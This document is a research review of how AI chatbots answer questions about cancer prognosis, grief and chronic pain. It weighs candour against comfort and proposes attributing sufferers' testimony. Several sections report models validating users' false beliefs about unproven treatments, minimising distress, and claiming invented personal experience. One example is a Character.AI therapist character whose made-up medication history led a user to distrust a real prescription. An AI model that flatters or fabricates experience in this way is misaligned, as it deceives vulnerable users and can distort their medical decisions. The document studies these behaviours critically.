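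The doctors gave these estimates to researchers, so any errors in them were honest mistakes rather than attempts to soften bad news. For *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer Near the End of Life*, Lamont and Christakis (2001) asked the doctors of 326 cancer patients how long they thought each patient would live, and what estimate they would give if the patient insisted on one. The doctors would give their frank estimate only 37% of the time. Otherwise they would give none, or one they knew was too long or too short.

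The doctors' own estimates of survival were mostly too hopeful, so even a patient who insisted on an honest answer and got one would often have heard a figure far too long. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* reports that the doctors' estimates in that study had a median of 75 days, while the patients lived for a median of 26.

Doctors can predict survival better when the question allows for uncertainty. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked oncologists to estimate how long 90%, 50% and 10% of patients similar to theirs would live. These worst-case, middle and best-case estimates were well calibrated. For example, 10% of the patients died sooner than the worst-case estimate, which is the expected share. More recently, *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* found that doctors and nurses working together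 were right 61.9% of the time when predicting whether a patient would live for days, weeks or months.

Many patients also misunderstand what treatment can do. *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread at diagnosis. Chemotherapy does not cure such cancers, but when asked how likely it was to cure them, 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer gave an answer other than "not at all likely". These figures include people who thought a cure only a little likely and people who didn't know. The study did not record what doctors had told the patients, some of whom may have understood the truth but not wanted to say it to an interviewer.

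Patients who gave their doctors a perfect score for communication had 1.9 times the odds of being mistaken as those who gave the lowest scores. *Clinicians’ and Advanced Cancer Patients’ Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity* reports a similar pattern from 2020–2023. Of 986 patients, 74% misjudged whether treatment could cure them, and those with more optimistic expectations were more satisfied with their oncologists.

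Neither study shows that hopeful talk caused the higher ratings, because optimistic patients may rate everything more highly. But if hopeful talk does raise ratings, patients' ratings would be a risky guide for preference training, which already tends to reward pleasing replies.

### Whether candour harms patients

Doctors have a humane reason for softening hard truths. In *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, an oncologist discussing a program that predicts death within six months said "you never want to take away hope".

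The evidence on candour is somewhat reassuring. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, a systematic review, includes a Japanese experiment by Mori and colleagues (2019). In it, 105 women who had had surgery for breast cancer watched videos of a doctor breaking bad news, with or without figures such as a two-year survival rate. They felt less uncertain after the version with figures, and no more anxious. However, the consultation was simulated, and none of the women was receiving the news herself.

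The same information can help people and upset them. In another study in that review, people considered three scenarios for survival. Women were more likely than men to find the scenarios helpful for planning, but also more likely to find the worst case upsetting. People aged 50 or under were also more likely to find the worst case upsetting than people aged 70 or over.

*Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness* concludes that many, but not all, patients and families value a clear and compassionate prognosis that includes the uncertainty. Some people suffer from knowing. *What outcomes do studies use to measure the impact of prognostication* quotes a caregiver whose relative knew his prognosis and became depressed in his final week. But it also describes patients who were distressed by not knowing, and many who knew they had little time and still needed hope.

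Patients may not take in the facts they are told. *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer* describes a trial that gave some patients the option of seeing survival statistics. Overall, the option did not significantly change how long patients expected to live. Those with pancreatic cancer became more realistic, while those with colorectal cancer seemed to become less so. A user may therefore not take in an accurate survival rate if an assistant mentions it only once, in the middle of a long reply.

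### What a model estimates when asked directly

Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, tested how well models predict survival with cancer. They turned medical records into short descriptions of patients, including age, stage, where the cancer had spread and which mutations it carried. They asked the model for the probability that the patient would be alive at six-month intervals over the next ten years.

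These 21 probabilities trace a survival curve, S(t). The expected survival within ten years is the area under it:

E = ∫₀¹⁰ S(t) dt

For instance, if the probability of being alive fell in a straight line from 100% now to zero in four years, the expected survival would be two years.

The researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol with random survival forests, statistical models that combine many decision trees. They trained a separate forest for each cancer in each of two sets of records. GPT-5.6-Sol had no special training for the task. The table shows some of the average errors, in years.

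| Cancer | Records | GPT-5.6-Sol | Trained forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | MSK-CHORD | 2.35 | 2.16 |
| Prostate | MSK-CHORD | 5.52 | 6.58 |
| Pancreatic | Providence | 2.93 | 2.77 |
| Colorectal | Providence | 7.71 | 6.54 |

MSK-CHORD is a public dataset that might have been in the model's training data. The Providence records are private, so the model could not have memorised them.

The language model was nearly as accurate as the trained forests for several cancers, but its errors were still large for individual patients. The lung cancer patients in the MSK-CHORD test had an average recorded survival of only 2.5 years. For patients who were still alive, that average includes only the time up to their last contact. The researchers had to estimate when those patients would die, so the errors are approximate.

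GPT-5.6-Sol was also worse than the forest at identifying which patients were at greater risk. The researchers measured this with the concordance index, roughly the share of patient pairs in which the one with the higher predicted risk dies first. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.75 and the forest scored 0.82. The forest also scored higher for every other cancer in both datasets.

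The model tended to underestimate long survival. Its average curves matched real survival best over the first three years in MSK-CHORD and the first five in Providence, then fell below it. The ten-year limit shortens the estimate for anyone who lives longer than that, but it can't explain why the curves were too low before year ten.

This post-trained model's survival estimates are therefore not overly optimistic. The study did not test a base model, so it cannot show whether post-training changed the estimates. But if the same model gave a patient a falsely cheerful answer, the reason would probably not be an inability to estimate typical survival.

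Missing details would not always justify a vague answer. For lung cancer in MSK-CHORD, the stage and progression of the disease were enough to bring the average error to 2.39 years, nearly as low as with the full description, and many patients could type that information into a chatbot.

A pessimistic survival estimate can also do harm. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI tools in palliative care, warns about self-fulfilling predictions. Doctors who expect a patient to die early might give less treatment, which could make the patient die sooner. The checklist favours ranges, or best, worst and most likely cases, over a single figure.

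### What patients hear from chatbots

The study by Zambrano Chaves and colleagues resembles the one in which doctors gave their estimates to researchers. It does not show what the model would tell a frightened person who asks, "How long do I have?"

For *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five public chatbots 53 questions about lung cancer prognosis in April 2026, using the same websites that patients use. They drew the questions from sources such as patient communities and online forums. Five health professionals rated the 265 replies without knowing which chatbot had written them, and classified 64 as unsafe.

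| Chatbot | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 90.6% |
| ChatGPT | 79.2% |
| Copilot | 77.4% |
| Doubao | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek | 62.3% |

The main problem in 13 of the unsafe replies was too much certainty about the prognosis or the chance of a cure. Another ten gave unsupported or inaccurate figures. So some chatbots do answer questions about survival directly.

These scores don't measure candour, however. The raters had to mark a reply as unsafe if it made a definite survival prediction, caused excessive fear or hopelessness, or failed to say that AI should not replace a clinician's advice. The best replies acknowledged uncertainty and referred the patient to a clinician. A chatbot could meet those requirements without ever saying that most people with the user's stage of cancer die within a few years. Jiang and colleagues published the full replies, so other researchers could check how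 many give a realistic range of survival times, and how many are accurate but so qualified that a reader would miss the prognosis.

ChatGPT gave at least one terminally ill patient a blunt estimate of how long he had left. In *ChatGPT has given me 30 days to live*, Fine (2025) describes living with stage 4 pancreatic cancer after ChatGPT estimated that he had 30 to 90 days. He was still alive when the article appeared 20 days later. He does not quote the conversation, so readers can't tell how he asked or what else the reply contained.

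After getting the estimate, Fine had ChatGPT make a checklist for putting his affairs in order, spent time with his family, and agreed to direct a charity race a few weeks later. His case shows that a chatbot can give someone a very short prognosis and that the person can still find things to hope for, but it can't show how often either happens.

Other patients value chatbots for being gentle. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study based on patients' diaries, one participant wrote that the model considered their feelings and didn't talk down to them the way many doctors did. Participants also said that learning what to expect made them less anxious. This suggests that a chatbot can be both gentle and informative, though the diaries don't establish whether the information was accurate. *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors' Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools* found that some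 survivors disliked chatbots' lack of empathy, while several said they didn't want empathy from a chatbot at all.

*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with 100 questions, many of which contained a biased assumption, such as that Black patients need fewer opioids because they tolerate more pain. Three palliative care doctors rated the answers and reported some bias in about a third of their ratings, most often because the model had not challenged the assumption. Agreement among the doctors was poor, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, but if current models behave similarly, a dying person's ethnicity or age could affect the advice they get about pain relief, even if the model discusses their prognosis honestly.

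### Grief that changes without ending

Unlike a prognosis, a reassurance about grief can't be checked by any particular date. In 1996 the counsellor Lois Tonkin described a mother whose child had died some years before. The mother had expected her grief to shrink with time, but it stayed as large as ever while her life gradually grew around it. For other people, grief does ease a great deal. A reply that promises relief with time will be true for some mourners but could make others think they are grieving wrongly.

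Almajed and ALdayel (2025), in *Incongruent Positivity*, measured how often supportive replies are positive in a way that doesn't suit the situation. They collected 379 posts from Reddit forums about stress and grief, and 366 from forums giving advice on relationships and other matters. They paired each post with its highest-ranked human reply and a reply written by a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Two trained raters marked whether each reply was dismissive (implying that the person was overreacting), minimising (playing down the problem with generic advice) or unrealistic.

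| Fault | Model, stress and grief | People, stress and grief |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | 15.4% | 7.0% |
| Minimising | 33.0% | 26.8% |
| Unrealistic | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |

The model very rarely gave outright false hope. Its more common fault was minimising the problem, though on the advice forums it did this in 19.4% of its replies, compared with 56.8% of human replies.

The model also often told people that their distress was temporary. Human replies to the posts about stress and grief more often mentioned a similar experience. Raters who compared the two replies to each of these posts found the human one more comforting in 50.1% of cases. On the advice posts, they preferred the model's reply in 65.8% of cases.

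This is weak evidence about current assistants. Llama 3.2 1B has a billion parameters, far fewer than the models most people use. The raters often disagreed about the stress and grief posts, with an agreement score of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some figures also seem wrong. The shares of replies with at least one fault and with none should add up to 100%, but the published shares for the model's replies to these posts add up to 69%. The study also combined stress with grief, so it gives no separate result for people who had lost someone.

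Almajed and ALdayel also fine-tuned two other models on supportive replies that expressed either strong or weak emotion. Training on strong emotion led to more minimising, which reached 53.4% of one model's replies to the stress and grief posts. Training on weak emotion produced more replies with none of the three faults. A classifier with only moderate accuracy labelled the replies, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the result suggests that training a model to express more feeling may also teach it to offer quick reassurance.

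Larger models may handle bereavement better. In Flathers and colleagues' test, models described leaving ordinary grief untreated as reasonable, though they often suggested professional help too. The study did not examine whether the replies included a promise that the grief would end. Researchers could check this by asking people bereaved at different times to read the replies and say what each one led them to expect.

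### Pain that people manage but do not cure

People with chronic pain often describe two hard truths that a comforting reply may avoid. The pain may never go away, and people around them, including doctors, have doubted it. In 2013, Francine Toye and colleagues brought together 77 qualitative studies of chronic musculoskeletal pain and described a long struggle to be believed. They also found people who had moved forward with their lives while still in pain, which for some included realising that there was no cure.

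For people with chronic pain, hoping for a cure can make it harder to hope for other things. Someone who has had nerve pain for six years may put off changing jobs or adapting their home because the next treatment might make either unnecessary. Telling them that "with the right support, many people find relief" encourages them to keep waiting.

The evidence on what assistants tell people with chronic pain is indirect. The cancer studies are a poor substitute, because doctors can measure survival more clearly than improvement in pain. Cheng and colleagues found that models often offered only ways to cope, but they tested requests about personal problems in general. For someone whose pain has no cure, learning to cope may be the most realistic advice. That advice softens the truth if the assistant uses it to avoid saying that the pain will probably last.

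In the lung cancer study, Jiang and colleagues identified 64 unsafe replies, and in ten of them the chatbot had overstated the influence of lifestyle or psychology. Assistants that make the same mistake about chronic pain could repeat the disbelief that people have met elsewhere. A person who has spent years hearing that the pain is in their head may take "Stress can make pain worse" as one more doubt, even though it is true. An assistant could first say that pain can be real and severe even when scans show nothing, and then explain how stress might affect it.

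An assistant can also be too bleak. Telling everyone that their pain is permanent would be as much a distortion as promising relief.

### When gentleness becomes distortion

An assistant can tell someone the truth gently without changing the facts. It can ask how much they want to know, begin with what they already understand, use plain words and stop after the main point. Gentleness becomes distortion when it leaves the person with a false belief about something they asked about or are about to base a decision on.

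By this standard, a reply can omit a lot without distorting anything. For example, an answer about how to manage nausea during chemotherapy does not need to include a survival estimate.

Researchers could test for distortion by asking people what they believe after reading a reply. They could use the question Weeks and colleagues asked in their survey about how likely patients thought chemotherapy was to cure them. If a model tells a clinician that a cure is very unlikely, but most people who read its reply to a patient think a cure is somewhat likely, the reply to the patient has distorted the facts, even if it is kind. The readers should include people who have had cancer, since healthy volunteers may notice different things.

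A patient who wrongly thinks there is some chance of cure may accept months of side effects they would otherwise refuse. Weeks and colleagues cite studies in which people with advanced cancer would accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of cure, but would refuse the same treatment if it would substantially extend their lives without any chance of curing them.

### When the patient has not asked

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* describes people who gave chatbots screenshots of their medical reports because they had received the results before a doctor could explain them. Suppose a woman uploads a scan report and asks what "hepatic metastases" means. An honest answer has to include the fact that the cancer has spread to her liver, but it doesn't have to include how long she will live, because she hasn't asked.

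The family medicine residents interviewed for *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation* thought that patients must be the ones to choose whether to hear a survival estimate. An assistant can offer that choice by saying, "This can also affect the outlook. Would you like to talk about that now, or wait until you see your doctor?" If the patient would rather wait, leaving out the survival figures is filtering. Vaguely remarking that many people do well is not filtering, because it answers, perhaps falsely, a question the patient chose not to ask.

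Waiting to be asked also has a drawback, because some people don't know there is anything to ask about. According to *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, many oncologists avoid discussing prognosis, particularly early in the illness, and among surveyed patients with metastatic cancer, the subject first came up about a month before death. If the woman writes that she plans to postpone her daughter's visit until next year, when treatment is over, the assistant has a reason to raise the subject again. It could ask whether her doctors have talked with her about what the next year may be like. That would give her a chance to learn her prognosis before she postpones the visit, without forcing a survival estimate on her.

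### When someone asks for hope

A man with a terminal diagnosis writes, "Please tell me people beat this." He wants reassurance, but he may also want to know whether people do. If half of people like him live for more than a year and one in ten for more than four, the assistant can tell him about the one in ten. But it would mislead him if it left out the half who die within a year, or suggested that the long survivors fought harder. It can also ask what he is hoping for, because he may want to attend a wedding or have a summer without pain, and those may be possible.

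Patients may put their hope in a treatment that doesn't work. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 15 standard cancer treatments and 15 unproven alternatives, with simulated users whose beliefs either matched the evidence or contradicted it. Models gave unsafe answers in 14.4% of conversations when the user's beliefs contradicted the evidence and 5.1% when they matched it. For the alternative treatments alone, the rates were 15.4% when the user promoted the treatment and 1.6% when the user doubted it.

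These percentages probably overstate the danger to a hopeful patient. The last of the five messages in each conversation asked the model to write promotional material, which few frightened patients would do, and 105 of the 111 conversations with a critical failure involved such material. Three models failed in fewer than 1% of conversations, while the two worst failed in more than a third. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. They responded more carefully to a friend's cancer story when the user's beliefs went against the evidence, so they did not simply accept any testimony that supported the user.

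Unsafe answers were less common when the researchers sent the five messages in one conversation (5.2%) than when they sent each separately (14.7%). But longer conversations do not always help. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) found that a patient's wording can shift a model's account of the evidence, and that this effect was stronger in conversations with several turns. The shift was small. For questions in plain language, a model's answers agreed about the direction of the evidence 75.5% of the time when the framing was the same and 71.9% when it differed.

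### When a relative asks

Relatives may be even more hopeful than patients. In *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy*, 36% of family caregivers and 21% of patients believed at the start of treatment that it would cure the cancer. Only 13 caregivers and nine patients held that belief, so the difference could be due to chance. A caregiver who expects a cure may urge the patient to continue treatment the patient would rather stop.

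A daughter might describe her father's cancer and ask how long he has so she can decide when to take leave from work. A vague answer could lead her to take leave too late and miss her last months with him. The assistant can give a range for people in his situation, explain what would make it longer or shorter, and suggest questions for his doctors. It should also tell her that her description may be missing something important.

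She may also ask for help keeping the truth from him: "He doesn't know it's terminal. Help me write a card saying he'll be home by summer." She may be right that he doesn't want to know, and the assistant can't check. It can still write a loving card that makes no promise about the summer, and suggest that she ask him how much he wants to hear, since he may already suspect and be keeping quiet to protect her. When Fine was first ill, he also kept some of what ChatGPT had told him from his wife until he had spoken to a doctor.

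The father may read his daughter's conversation over her shoulder, or she may forward it to him, so the assistant should answer her in words he could bear to read, even if only she has asked for the figures.

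## Giving sufferers' testimony a place in the reply

A frank answer about prognosis still leaves out most of what other people with the illness could tell the user, such as how they get through a bad week. The user can ask for more of this. The developer can fine-tune the model on peer support, let it search a collection of real accounts, or have people with lived experience write its guidelines and rate its replies. These methods differ in how much testimony they bring into the reply and in whether the user can tell where it came from.

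### Asking for it in the prompt

Someone with nerve pain can ask the assistant what other people with it have written. This needs no retraining, but the user has to know that the assistant might have something to add. A developer can put a similar request in the system prompt. The developer can also tell the model to play a fellow sufferer, which is a different and riskier request.

In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) told three small models to reply as peers to posts from two online communities for people caring for relatives with dementia. Words such as "I" and "me" made up 4.2% of the text in human replies, compared with 1.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.9% for MedGemma and 0.2% for GPT-4o mini. The models also referred to the past less than half as often as people did.

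The researchers then read 1,000 human replies and 637 model replies. One carer had thought turning off the stove would keep their mother safe, but the mother found another way to use it. The models' replies identified such dangers but rarely included a story that would help a reader foresee one. GPT-4o mini, for instance, praised a carer's instinct to protect a relative from scams.

The peer role therefore produced sympathy but little of the detail that makes testimony useful. Role-playing doesn't seem to improve accuracy either, since giving models a person's background did not improve their predictions of that person's responses in Binz and colleagues' experiments. Goel and colleagues did not test the more direct approach of asking models what carers have reported.

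### Fine-tuning on peer support

*Aligning with Lived Experience* is the fullest test of whether training can do better. The researchers collected posts written between 2011 and 2021 from 55 Reddit mental health communities, and kept 4,455 that asked for peer support and had at least three suitable comments. For each post, GPT-4.1 combined the comments into one reference answer. It also wrote a bad answer, which might dismiss the person's feelings or tell them that others had it worse.

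The researchers trained three small models on 3,118 of these posts, first by supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers and then by direct preference optimization, with the bad answers as the rejected replies. They tested them on 668 other posts.

For scoring, another model split each reply into separate recommendations, such as keeping a journal of triggers. A recommendation counted as a match if it was close in meaning to one in the reference answers to similar posts. Tone distance is how far the mix of emotional language in the replies differed from that in the reference answers. In the table, a higher match and a lower tone distance are better.

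| Model | Measure | Prompt only | After fine-tuning | After preference training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | Match | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Match | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MediPhi-Instruct | Match | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3-4B | Tone distance | 2.73 | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Tone distance | 3.23 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| MediPhi-Instruct | Tone distance | 2.76 | 2.65 | 2.73 |

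The match score rose by more than half for the two general-purpose models, but even in the best result, only about half of a reply's recommendations resembled the community's. MediPhi, a medical model, barely improved, perhaps because its initial score was already close to the others' final scores. Only Gemma's tone clearly moved towards that of the reference answers.

Preference training added almost nothing. The rejected answers were so plainly bad that learning to avoid them probably taught the models little about how a good peer reply differs from a good generic one.

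The gains also varied by subject. After both stages, Gemma's match score doubled on posts about trauma and abuse but rose only 11% on posts about compulsive disorders. Qwen's score rose 20% on trauma and nearly 400% on compulsive disorders. The compulsive disorders category covers just four communities, so its percentages may be unreliable.

A separate measure compared the topics of the replies with those of the reference answers. After both stages of training, all three models scored lower on it, and Gemma's score on trauma posts fell by about a third. The researchers found that the replies had moved towards broad supportive themes. So the models learned to recommend more of what peers recommend, but their replies lost some of the content specific to each problem.

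These results are weak evidence of how much of the peer voice came back, because a commenter's story about a bad night scores nothing unless it includes a recommendation. GPT-4.1 had condensed several people's comments into 200–300 words before training, which probably removed much of the personal detail. The study did not score individual Reddit comments this way, so it's hard to know how far a score of 0.5 is below a real peer's.

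The comparison with prompting is also limited. The untrained models were told to write as a supportive Reddit user, acknowledge the poster's feelings and give practical suggestions, but they weren't asked what people with the same problem had reported. Asking for that might have closed part of the gap.

Another problem is that the researchers told GPT-4.1 to hide that it was summarising other people when it wrote the reference answers. Their instructions banned phrases such as "others said", told it to "own the knowledge", and offered "I've found that..." as an acceptable wording. A model trained on such answers learns to present a stranger's experience as common knowledge or as its own. The instructions also required every suggestion to come from a real comment, which is a good safeguard. Developers could keep that rule, require the answers to acknowledge that they draw on other people's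 comments, and then test whether the match score falls.

### "I've been there too"

No language model has had nerve pain, cared for a parent or recovered from an eating disorder, so a model that claims such an experience is lying. Assistants seldom do this by default, and no model reply in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study claimed a personal experience. Models tend to make these claims when someone gives them a persona. In Goel and colleagues' study, Llama sometimes told carers that it had been in similar situations.

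Consumer groups have documented the same thing on Character.AI, a companion and role-playing platform. For *No license required* (2026), Hengesbach and Winters, of the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested five of its popular therapist and psychiatrist characters by posing as an adult unhappy with their antidepressants and their psychiatrist. One character replied, "I've been there too." It described being stuck on a medication that everyone had said was right, and feeling too broken for the doctors to fix.

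That invented history gave the user a reason to distrust a real prescription. The test consisted of one long conversation with each character, so it can't show how common such claims are. Notices on the site do tell users to treat everything as fiction. Hengesbach and Winters want lawmakers to prohibit general-purpose chatbots that misrepresent their experience, licences or privacy protections.

Telling users that they are talking to an AI may not be enough to keep them from taking invented testimony as real. In *Collective Voice*, Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that posed as someone who had recovered from an eating disorder. Twenty-six people with eating disorders used it for ten days, and used a similar chatbot without the invented past for another ten. They knew they were talking to an AI, but many believed that its stories drew on the experiences of real people who had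 recovered, and one assumed that the developers had collected such people's data. The model had made the stories up, because the researchers had no vetted collection of accounts to give it.

In one exchange, a participant wrote that she often felt like she wanted to die, especially at dawn, and asked whether the chatbot had ever felt that way. It answered that it had, many times, and that listening to music had helped. She was pleased to hear that it had gone through this too, though its answer gave her no evidence that anyone had.

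A model can also easily invent a story that fits the reader. In *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026), GPT-4o mini wrote health stories by imaginary peers for older adults, and tailored some to each reader's survey answers. A reader who finds a real account that closely resembles their own life learns that someone like them exists and what happened to that person, neither of which they can learn from a story invented to match them.

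### What makes attributed testimony checkable

An assistant can pass on people's experience honestly by attributing it, as in "many people with long-term pain say that mornings are worst". Goel and colleagues accept "many caregivers feel this way" as a general statement, but object to "many caregivers have shared with me" because it implies that the model has listened to them.

Attribution alone doesn't make the claim true. A model writing from its weights usually can't identify the posts behind "many people say", and may have produced the phrase because it sounds right. With retrieval, the system searches a collection for relevant accounts and adds them to the model's input, so the reply can link to them. The collection might resemble the 659 recovery accounts on Slade and colleagues' website. If an author withdraws an account, the developer can delete it from the collection, but removing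 its influence from a model that has trained on it is much harder.

A model can still misreport what it retrieves. *The Labor of Storytelling* (2026) describes a safeguard in a system that helps people with chronic illness tell their stories. The system splits what a person said into separate claims and attaches the person's own words to each one, under the instruction "Only extract what the person actually expressed." A summary of many people's accounts could likewise link each sentence to the passages behind it, so that a user who doubts the sentence can read them.

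The summary also has to count people rather than posts. Suppose a collection holds 300 posts by 90 people with nerve pain, and 60 of the posts describe mornings as the worst time. One person wrote 40 of those, and 20 other people wrote one each. Another nine people describe evenings as worst, and the other 60 people never mention a time of day. It would be accurate to write that 21 of the 30 people who mention a time of day find mornings worst. It would be wrong to write that most people with nerve pain feel worst in the morning, because 60 of the 90 people didn't mention a time and forum members may not be typical patients.

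Checking sources can conflict with the privacy of the people who wrote them. Goel and colleagues paraphrased the human replies in their paper to make them harder to trace, which protects the carers but prevents readers from checking the original wording. The best collection would therefore come from people who have agreed to let an assistant quote them.

### Involving people who have lived through it

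People with the condition can notice errors that a source check would miss, such as a summary that quotes everyone correctly but makes a rare experience seem normal. Some developers already consult them about products. *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)* describes how five peer recovery coaches advised on an addiction-recovery chatbot's tone and on which content and local resources it should retrieve. In Hong Kong, people with lived experience helped design a depression chatbot and then tried it in repeated supervised sessions, according to *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*.

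Such people could also rate the replies used in preference training, and they would apply a standard that crowdworkers lack. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management*, people who had lived with depression cared whether information applied to them as well as whether it was accurate.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes interviews with three experts, with between four and 13 years of clinical experience, about why they disagreed when rating AI replies on mental health. People who have had the same illness will presumably disagree too, so developers should keep each person's judgements separate instead of averaging them.

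Whether a model may claim to have had an experience should not depend on ratings. Raters may well find "I've been there too" comforting, and preference training would then make such claims more common. A written rule against them, enforced by a penalty in the reward, would be safer.

### The nerve-pain question answered again

Suppose the user has named their condition, the facts are as before, and the assistant has retrieved accounts from people who agreed to share them. It could write:

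"Your pain probably won't go away completely. After six years, most people with your condition still have some pain, though a minority improve a lot. Many find it easier to live with. One person who'd had it for nine years wrote that things changed when they stopped organising their life around the day the pain would go, though mornings were still bad. Not everyone has found that, and people who recover may stop posting, so you can't know from these stories what will happen to you. Are you wondering what else to try, or whether you can keep going?"

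The reply gives the prognosis first and bases it on clinical evidence, which the assistant should link separately from the stories. It now attributes the nine years to the person who lived them. It keeps the detail about mornings because an account with no remaining difficulty would be less believable and less useful.

The reply leaves out only the original post's remark that this change did more than the last two drugs, because the post doesn't name the drugs and a reader could take the remark as a reason to stop a prescription. If the user asks about medication, the assistant can include the remark and caution against reading it that way.

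The reply ends with a question because the assistant can't yet tell which of two people it is answering. If the user says they are struggling to keep going, the assistant should ask directly about suicide, offer a crisis line and help them think of someone to contact before sharing more stories. If the user has already hinted at suicide, the assistant should ask about it first, before giving any prognosis.

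### Objections to attributed replies

People may like a reply that quotes sufferers less than one from a chatbot that pretends to have suffered itself. After using both chatbots, 18 of Choi and colleagues' 26 participants reported a stronger bond with the one that claimed to have recovered, and two with the other. One participant said the chatbot that claimed to have recovered seemed to share the same emotions. A reply that introduces testimony with "one person wrote" is unlikely to have that effect.

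Despite the bond, thirteen participants preferred the plain chatbot overall and nine preferred the pretended peer, though the difference could be due to chance. More than half trusted the two equally. Some found the peer's stories too vague to believe. Another participant felt further from recovery after hearing that the chatbot had already recovered, which could also happen with true stories.

The appeal of a humanlike chatbot may also fade. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults used versions of a model adjusted to seek or avoid a relationship with them. The relationship-seeking versions expressed simulated emotion, made jokes and claimed lived experience. On a 100-point scale, people found them 11 points more engaging in the first session but only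 four by the twentieth, and no more helpful overall. Preference training usually relies on ratings of brief conversations, so it would overestimate how much people value these traits in the long run. The trial varied the traits together, so it can't isolate the effect of claiming lived experience.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for support. On the whole, they ranked honesty above warmth. But what people say they want can differ from what comforts them. None of these studies tested attributed testimony. A trial could present the same account as one person's story or as plain advice, and ask readers some weeks later which had helped. Goel and colleagues recommend directing users to human peers if they mainly want the company of someone who has been through something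 similar.

A second objection is that the assistant may misreport a group. "People with chronic pain say" sounds like a survey finding, although the speakers may be a few dozen English-speaking forum members. A false generalisation can also do more damage than a false first-person story, because it is a claim about what is normal for people like the user. Links and counts let a careful reader catch some of these errors, but most people won't open the links. The wording therefore has to be modest, and often the evidence supports no more than "one person" or "several people on this forum".

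The most serious objection is that the reply may reach someone at risk of suicide. Keeping dangerous accounts out of the collection would reduce the risk, but a prognosis of "probably not completely" could still hurt someone hoping for a reason to stay alive. A developer could reasonably have the assistant ask everyone its question before giving the prognosis, though people who only want information would then have to wait one more message.

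Users' preferences can't settle how cautious a chatbot should be. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people with more severe problems were less likely to want a chatbot to escalate a crisis, and those who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more harmful behaviour by AI and more reliance on it. Most participants were already receiving clinical care. The most common reason they gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. It would be especially worth collecting accounts from people who feared being a burden, told someone anyway and were glad they did.
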